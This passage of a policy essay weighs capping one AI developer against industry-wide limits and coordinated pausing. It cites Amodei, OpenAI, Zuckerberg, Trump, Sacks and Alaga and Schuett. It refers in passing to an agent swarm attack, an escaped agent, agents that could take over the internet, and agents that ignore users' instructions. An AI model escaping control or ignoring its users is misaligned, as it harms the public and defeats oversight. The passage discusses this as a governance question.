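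In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that limits should cover all developers. He thought it a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within six to twelve months a comparable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law impeded this. Their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. If he is right that the whole industry shares the weakness, capping only the company that had the first accident would be unfair and would leave most of the danger in place.

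OpenAI said that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagrees. In a post quoted in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he argued that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it. He said that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company is liable if its systems cause harm. He also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked anyone else to wait. He supports independent evaluators, and he suggested that laboratories devote most of their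 computing to products instead of racing to make AI improve itself.

His argument is strongest for failures that customers notice. The victims of an escaped agent may not be customers of the company that trained it, in which case they cannot punish the company by switching to a competitor. They can sue, but the company cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic's total assets were $147 billion in June 2026, and even with the proceeds of its share sale, they might not cover the damage Amodei described. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability.

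President Trump's objection is mainly about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He promised never to "stifle" AI's growth and argued that existing agencies, such as the Justice Department, and company self-regulation already provide safeguards. He also called AI companies' warnings a hoax. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer rivals, and said that a company could slow down without anyone's permission if it feared its own models.

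Zuckerberg's and Trump's objections are weaker against a cap on one developer. Zuckerberg wants each company to answer for its own safety, which is consistent with capping a company that has failed to do so. Trump wants the United States to stay ahead, and it could with one developer capped, as long as the other American developers remained a few months behind that developer and China remained six to twelve months behind it. Sacks's suspicion would take a different form, because competitors would gain from a cap on D and so would have a reason to exaggerate its failures. The regulator would need to check their accusations carefully.

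Other critics think an industry-wide slowdown is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose something between a limit on one developer and a permanent limit on all. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work too. D would no longer lose its place to its rivals by admitting a problem, which should make it more willing to report one. The rivals would also have a reason to care about D's safety, because its failures would interrupt their work. The scheme suits a danger that could appear in any similar model much better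 than it suits a badly configured server at D, which would leave the other developers waiting for D to make a repair that they did not need.
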